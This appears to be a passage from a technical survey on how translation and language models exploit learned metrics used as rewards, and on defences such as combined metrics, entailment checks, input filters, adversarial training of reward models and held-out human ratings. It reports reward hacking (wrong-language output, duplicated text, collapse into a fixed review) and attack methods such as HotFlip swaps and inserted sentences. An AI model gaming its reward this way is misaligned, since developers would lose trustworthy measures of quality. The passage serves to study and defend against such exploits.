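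Training had exposed and amplified several faults in MetricX, which gave high scores to fluent paraphrases in the source language, to translations into the wrong language, and to translations that added or left out content. In one example, a model produced Korean instead of Chinese when translating an English sentence, and MetricX gave it -2.36 on a scale from -25 to 0, where 0 is best. A much smaller model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues think it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly.

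Their repaired reward, WALAR, adds two checks:

$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the output is in the wrong language}\\[2pt] \text{MetricX}+20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A language-identification program makes the first check, and an accompanying tool masks passages in another language so that a model cannot raise its score by mixing languages. The $F_1$ term measures word alignment, using a multilingual embedding model to link each source word to translated words with a similar meaning. Precision is the number of links divided by the number of words in the translation, so added content lowers it. Recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the source, so omissions lower it.

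The table shows what each part contributed. The BLEU and xCOMET columns are averages over translations from seven languages, including English and Swahili. For xCOMET, any output in the wrong language counts as a failure. The references averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
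| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check fixed the most obvious failure, but BLEU stayed below the original model's because the translations were too long. Adding word alignment brought them close to the right length. xCOMET scored the overlong translations slightly higher than WALAR's, so a developer who relied on it alone would have chosen the worse reward. In a separate comparison, increasing the weight on word alignment from 20 to 25 lowered BLEU from 19.7 to 16.7.

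Human judges confirmed that WALAR improved the translations. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR-trained model in 42% of comparisons and the original in 24%. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Better metrics have not solved the problem, since MetricX-24 was among the strongest of 2024 and training on it alone caused a collapse. But MetricX was used without references here. BLEURT always uses one, which should make some of these faults harder to exploit, although the hotel review shows that a reference does not always prevent this.

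### BLEU as a reward for large language models

Word overlap has recently found some use again as a reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU to train language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to follow general instructions, rather than to translate or summarise. They first compared BLEU with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU matched those choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a learned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

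They then trained models with GRPO, using either BLEU or the reward model as the reward, and scored them on four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The last column shows the model's official version, which its developer had trained far more extensively.

| Model | Before training | BLEU reward | Learned reward model | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
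| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 40.1 |

Training on BLEU worked almost as well as training on the learned reward model for both Qwen models, and slightly better for Llama. Random rewards, used as a control, barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse. Chang and colleagues also trained on BERTScore and on a combination of BLEU and ROUGE, and got results similar to BLEU's.

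Two human annotators also found the BLEU-trained model competitive. They compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models and rated its answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures include ties, and the annotators were co-authors who agreed with each other only moderately, so the comparison can rule out a collapse in quality but not a small difference.

The BLEU-trained Qwen models picked up a habit of opening answers with "Certainly!", which the smaller one did more than half the time. This is probably not gaming, because fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so it would seldom raise BLEU. Models trained on the learned reward had a similar habit of starting with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

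These results are much better than those of the ROUGE-trained summariser from 2017, probably because the newer models already wrote fluently and stronger models could supply good references. It probably also helped that BLEU counts runs of up to four words, so a string of fragments scores poorly. But the training lasted only about 1,250 updates (one pass over 5,000 prompts, with four prompts per update), and Chang and colleagues did not test longer runs. In the English-to-German experiment, BLEURT scores were still rising after 5,000 steps.

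## Making learned metrics harder to exploit

The English-to-German translator could collapse into hotel reviews because BLEURT was its entire training objective. Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the same translation task. The first puts back the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss, as the mixed loss for ROUGE-trained summarisers did:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

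A translator that puts most of its probability on one hotel review gives little to the words of the real references, so the second loss becomes large. As Yan and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ from 1, the other metrics fell less and less, and eventually not at all. The best values were 0.6 and 0.4, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics rose.

The learned metrics rose less than they had early in the BLEURT-only run, before that run collapsed. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much of the earlier gain was real.

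The second repair leaves the loss alone and rewards a combination of two metrics.

| Reward | Variety of output (entropy, in bits) | Effect on other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 6.58 | BLEU, BERTScore, COMET and UniTE collapsed |
| BLEURT and BERTScore | 11.55 | BLEU roughly steady, COMET and UniTE up |
| BLEURT and COMET | 11.55 | BLEU roughly steady, UniTE up about 14.5% |

The translator stopped repeating itself with either combination, but this doesn't show that its translations were good. The rise in COMET scores is better evidence for the pairing with BERTScore, because that reward didn't include COMET.

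### Why a second metric helps

BLEURT gives the hotel review about 0.87 against an unrelated reference. Suppose an honest translation gets 0.75 from BLEURT and 0.30 from BLEU, while the review gets 0 from BLEU because it shares no words with the reference. The review beats the translation on BLEURT alone but loses, 0.435 to 0.525, when the two metrics are averaged equally. It would win a weighted average only if BLEURT had more than about 71% of the weight.

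Yan and colleagues explain their results similarly. They think sentence-level metrics let the translation model neglect details, and that word-level information prevents this. That can't be the whole explanation, because COMET also scores whole sentences and worked just as well when combined with BLEURT. COMET probably helped because it doesn't overrate hotel reviews as BLEURT does.

Newer translation systems use the same remedy. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to reason before translating. When they rewarded only a COMET-type metric, its score rose but BLEU fell quickly, which they attributed to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they rewarded the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores rose throughout training in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. This shows that the two scores can rise together, but because both were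 in the reward, it is weak evidence of better translations. A fall in BLEU alone does not prove gaming either, as the human ratings of BLEURT-selected translations showed.

A developer can also build word-level information into the learned metric itself. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) observed that BLEU and chrF react to wrong names and numbers, which COMET and BLEURT sometimes miss. They added sentence-level features and word-level tags to learned metrics during training. The resulting metrics penalised these errors more heavily and agreed better with human judgments in several language pairs.

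Word matching would not help BLEURT choose between a false copy and a true paraphrase, because BLEU, which relies on word matching, gets that choice wrong far more often than BLEURT does.

### Adding an entailment model

Chen and Eger addressed that choice by mixing each ordinary metric $M$ with their entailment classifier $N$:

$$C=w\,N+(1-w)\,M$$

They first rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1. The Mali example shows why a small $w$ can be enough. BLEURT scored the false copy 0.047 higher than the paraphrase, but the classifier gave the paraphrase 0.983 and the false copy 0.030. Ignoring the rescaling, any weight above about 5% on the classifier reverses the order. The air pollution example, where BLEURT scored the wrong death toll 0.085 higher, needs a weight of about 10%.

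On translation, weights of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best. Averaged over all the metrics, they improved accuracy on the misleading pairs by 14% to 16% and agreement with human ratings by 5% to 6%, both in relative terms. At a weight of 0.2, BLEURT's agreement with human ratings got slightly worse, while the learned metrics' accuracy on misleading pairs rose by roughly 10% to 20%. A gain of that size would raise BLEURT's accuracy from 74.8% to between 82% and 90%. Chen and Eger still found this BLEURT mixture the best reference-based translation metric overall when they averaged ordinary and misleading tests.

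On summaries, the best weight for the classifier was 0.8, and the metrics tested, which did not include BLEURT, gained about 25% to 30% on both kinds of test. The classifier should count for more on summaries because by itself it already agreed with human ratings of them about as well as the leading metrics did.

The classifier is still weak on fluency errors, so the mixture depends on the other metric to catch them. The rescaling uses the lowest and highest scores in a batch, so a text's score can change depending on the other texts in the batch. Chen and Eger suggest using a fixed range based on earlier data. Long documents are also difficult. SummaC, which splits the article into sentences before checking entailment, got 53% on Chen and Eger's misleading summaries when it compared them with the article, against 72% for the plain classifier.

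Chen and Eger also mixed ordinary metrics with each other, but mixing in an English entailment classifier instead improved the combined results by about 17 points more on average. Adding another ordinary metric to BERTScore often made it easier to mislead. A second metric helps against a particular fault only if it lacks that fault, and most similarity metrics overrate false copies.

### Filtering the input

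A filter rejects suspicious text before the metric scores it. A simple filter for symbols would stop the part of Mu and Lim's attack aimed at BERTScore. To catch the broken sentences aimed at ROUGE, they tried two grammar checks on 100 news articles. The first parses the candidate and the reference and measures how many grammatical relations they share, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The second uses a program that corrects grammar.

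| System | Shared relations (higher is better) | Grammar correction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.131 | 1.73 |
| Bottom-Up | 0.145 | 1.88 |
| PNBERT | 0.179 | 2.15 |
| T5 | 0.198 | 1.59 |
| BART | 0.170 | 2.07 |
| SimCLS | 0.202 | 2.17 |
| Nonsense | 0.168 | 2.64 |

The parsing check barely works. It scores the nonsense above two real summarisers and almost level with BART, probably because the nonsense copies long stretches of the article with their grammar intact. The grammar corrector separates the nonsense from every real system, but it also ranks Pointer-generator, the weakest summariser in the comparison on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, ahead of BART and SimCLS. Mu and Lim warn that such checks may therefore increase disagreement with human ratings.

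That objection applies mainly to using the check as part of the score. As a gate, the check only has to reject the worst text, and how it ranks the systems that pass doesn't matter. But the figures are averages for whole systems, and a threshold that rejects most nonsense might also reject some decent individual summaries.

Mu and Lim expect attackers to respond with sentences that are grammatical but false. A grammar check would also do little against the hotel review, which is clumsy but mostly grammatical. Counting repeated outputs would catch it, just as the language check in WALAR, by Liu and colleagues, caught translations into the wrong language. Filters like these are effective and need few resources, but someone has to notice an exploit before they can design a filter for it.

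### Retraining the scorer as the translator changes

Training a translation model against a learned scorer moves its output away from the text the scorer learned from. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *RIVAL* when translating Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained a reward model to prefer translations by GPT-4o to those by Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve. The reward model picked the GPT-4o version 99.5% of the time. But when they trained Qwen against it, Qwen learned to add content that wasn't in the source. The reward kept rising, while the gap between Qwen's translations and GPT-4o's, as judged by GPT-4o, shrank and then grew again.

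RIVAL alternates between the two models. Li and colleagues freeze the translator and train the reward model $r$ to widen the difference

$$r(x,y_{\text{strong}})-r(x,y_{\text{current}})$$

between a strong translation and the translator's latest output for the same source $x$. Then they freeze the reward model and train the translator to score higher. In the next round, the reward model sees whatever tricks the translator has just learned, labelled as the worse translation. Some outputs from earlier rounds stay in the data so that old tricks don't become profitable again.

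The GPT-4o judge's average rating rose from 3.13 before training to 3.26 after the first round, which used ordinary training against a fixed scorer. It reached 3.68 after the second round and fell to 3.53 after the third. COMETKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, rose in the third round as well. GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations, so the judge may partly have given higher ratings to output that resembled its own.

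Li and colleagues concluded that training the reward model only to rank translations left the translation model too much freedom. On WMT news, they also trained the reward model to predict a translation's BLEU score. Each cell in the table shows BLEU, then COMETKiwi, for English to Chinese.

| Round | Ranking only | Ranking and predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 / 65.41 | 31.50 / 65.41 |
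| First | 33.34 / 69.64 | 34.76 / 69.12 |
| Second | 31.74 / 70.83 | 38.62 / 69.72 |
| Third | 30.14 / 71.91 | 39.39 / 72.60 |

The two metrics moved apart after the first round with ranking alone, but both kept rising when predicted BLEU was added. However, RIVAL has only a small advantage over the simpler method of fine-tuning Qwen directly on strong translations, which scored 38.77 and 71.39 without a reward model. RIVAL's reward model has 72 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the translator.

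The training also lowered scores for English-to-German translation, which it did not include. BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 and COMETKiwi from 71.53 to 68.74. Direct fine-tuning lowered them more, to 22.16 and 67.88.

### Training on attacks

RIVAL relies on the translator to find the scorer's faults, while adversarial training looks for them beforehand. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) applies adversarial training to search models, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and to reward models for chatbots. The paper doesn't cover translation or summarisation, but the scorers it studies do the same basic job as BLEURT.

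Most of their methods alter a text $y$ to make a worse version $\tilde y$, then add a penalty to the training loss whenever the altered version scores higher:

$$w\cdot\max\bigl(0,\ s(\tilde y)-s(y)\bigr)^2$$

Here $s$ is the score and $w$ is the strength of the training. The alterations include simple character and word edits, word swaps guided by the model's gradients (the HotFlip method), and inserted unrelated sentences. The combined version uses all three, along with small worst-case changes to the token vectors.

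To test a reward model, the researchers edited each answer that people had rejected, trying 256 variants per step, until it outscored the preferred answer or they reached 512 steps. For the last attack in the table, they inserted a random sentence into a good answer and counted any rise in score as a success. The cells show how often each attack succeeded, and the final column shows average accuracy on ordinary preference tests.

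| Reward model trained on | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

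Robustness carried over between simple edits and HotFlip swaps, which are both small local changes. It hardly carried over to fluent swaps, in which a language model proposes words that fit the context. Fluent swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model, although they took 83 edits on average instead of 49.

The transfer was worse for rerankers. Training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 21.1% to 0.2%, but slightly raised the success rate of simple edits, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training on simple edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%.

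The combined reward model lost only 0.4 points of ordinary accuracy, and the combined reranker gained 0.9 on its own measure of search quality. The high success rates partly reflect the size of the search, and Tamber and colleagues show that a smaller search can make a defence look much stronger than it is. A larger model was not a reliable defence either. In a family of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the largest was the most vulnerable to inserted sentences.

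The hardened scorers helped in training. Tamber and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, one against an ordinary reward model and one against the combined model. Gemini 3 Flash judged the second version's answers better in 46.3% of comparisons and the first's better in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original chatbot, the split was 46.1% to 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but modest. The second version also drifted less from the original, as expected if it found fewer exploits.

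The same penalty would suit BLEURT. Its developers could add altered candidates with known faults: repeated endings, swapped names and fluent but unrelated sentences. Judging by the results for reward models, this should help with those faults and close variants, but much less with new kinds.

### Correcting the score afterwards

Pombal and colleagues correct the evaluation and leave the translator and the metric unchanged. Their method, MintAdjust, applies when the developer knows which metric shaped the output. They tested it on the Tower-v2 entry to WMT's 2024 competition, whose translations were selected using COMET.

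MintAdjust needs no human ratings. It uses translations that no metric has influenced, such as the same system's greedy output, to train a random forest, which is an average of many small decision trees. The forest learns to predict each translation's COMET score from its chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores, and then predicts COMET for the competition entry. If selection raised the entry's COMET by two points without changing the other four metrics, the prediction does not change.

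Pombal and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with human ones, using the same scale as before, where 1 means full agreement. The second column covers only comparisons with the strongest competitors, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Method | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
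| WMT's own combination of metrics | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all systems, the correction gained a negligible 0.0001. Among strong systems, it gained 0.007 over uncorrected COMET and 0.03 to 0.04 over the usual practice of switching to another metric. The choice of inputs had a larger effect. Agreement over all systems fell to 0.607 when the inputs were only word-matching metrics. It rose to 0.851 with only metrics that use a reference, and to 0.866 when the forest learned from all the other competitors' translations.

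MintAdjust's inputs are also biased, though less than COMET. Pombal and colleagues hope that using several metrics will dilute the bias. MintAdjust's random forest also can't predict a score above the highest it saw in training, so it could undervalue a system truly much better than those it learned from.

### Does every check become a new target?

Adding a check to a reward gives the generator one more thing to exploit, as happened when Ichihara and colleagues combined BLEURT with a readability formula. RIVAL's predicted BLEU may have the same problem. Real BLEU measures how closely a translation's words match a reference, but a network's prediction of BLEU can be wrong in ways that a translation model could learn to exploit.

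The reply is that one text has to fool all the scorers at once, and this is harder if their faults differ. How much harder depends on what they share. Suppose $k$ scorers each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have errors with correlation $\rho$. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, averaging four scorers reduces the variance to 0.625 of the original, and adding more scorers can never bring it below 0.5. Averaging reduces only the errors that scorers don't share, so a model trained further against the average will learn to exploit the shared ones.

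Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, both in language model training and in best-of-N selection. Groups worked better if their members came from separate pretraining runs than if they differed only in fine-tuning, presumably because separately pretrained models share fewer faults. Even then, some exploits succeeded because every member made similar errors.

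Human ratings support using a combination of metrics to choose among candidate translations. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Ranks put all the metrics on one scale, and a candidate that comes first on one metric but near the bottom on the others is not chosen. Their best combination included BLEURT, MetricX and COMET-22 as well as BLEU and chrF. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Overall, this combination was significantly better than greedy decoding, while selection by a single metric was not.

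No fixed set of checks can rule out every exploit, but each added scorer catches some text that fools the others. The generator then has to produce rarer text to get an undeserved high score. The gain is largest when the new scorer works differently from the others, and small when it is another network fine-tuned on the same ratings.

### Held-out metrics and fresh human ratings

A held-out metric is one that played no part in training the generator or selecting its output. It is mainly useful for warning developers that the generator is exploiting another metric. COMET and BLEU both exposed the hotel reviews while BLEURT was still rising, so a developer watching either could have stopped the run. It is useful to pair a word-matching metric with a learned metric from another family, since they are unlikely to miss the same problems.

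A held-out metric gives weaker evidence when it shows no sign of gaming than when it does. In RIVAL's third round on subtitles, COMETKiwi scores kept rising while the GPT-4o judge's ratings fell. A metric also stops being held out once a developer uses it to choose between versions of a model, because the choice favors versions that score well on it.

Human ratings can settle such cases, but only if people rate the current output. Ratings from before training, or of last year's translations, are little help in judging text that training has since pushed towards flaws that a metric misses.

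Kovacs and colleagues' evaluation is a good model for collecting new human judgments. The same rater marked every version of a given passage, so a strict or lenient rater affected all the systems equally. A few hundred passages per language pair were enough to distinguish the combined metrics from greedy decoding.

Developers can use some of the fresh ratings to train the scorer to penalise the latest exploits. They have to keep the rest out of training and model selection and save them for the final evaluation, because evaluating on ratings that shaped the scorer would repeat the problem of metric interference, this time with human data.
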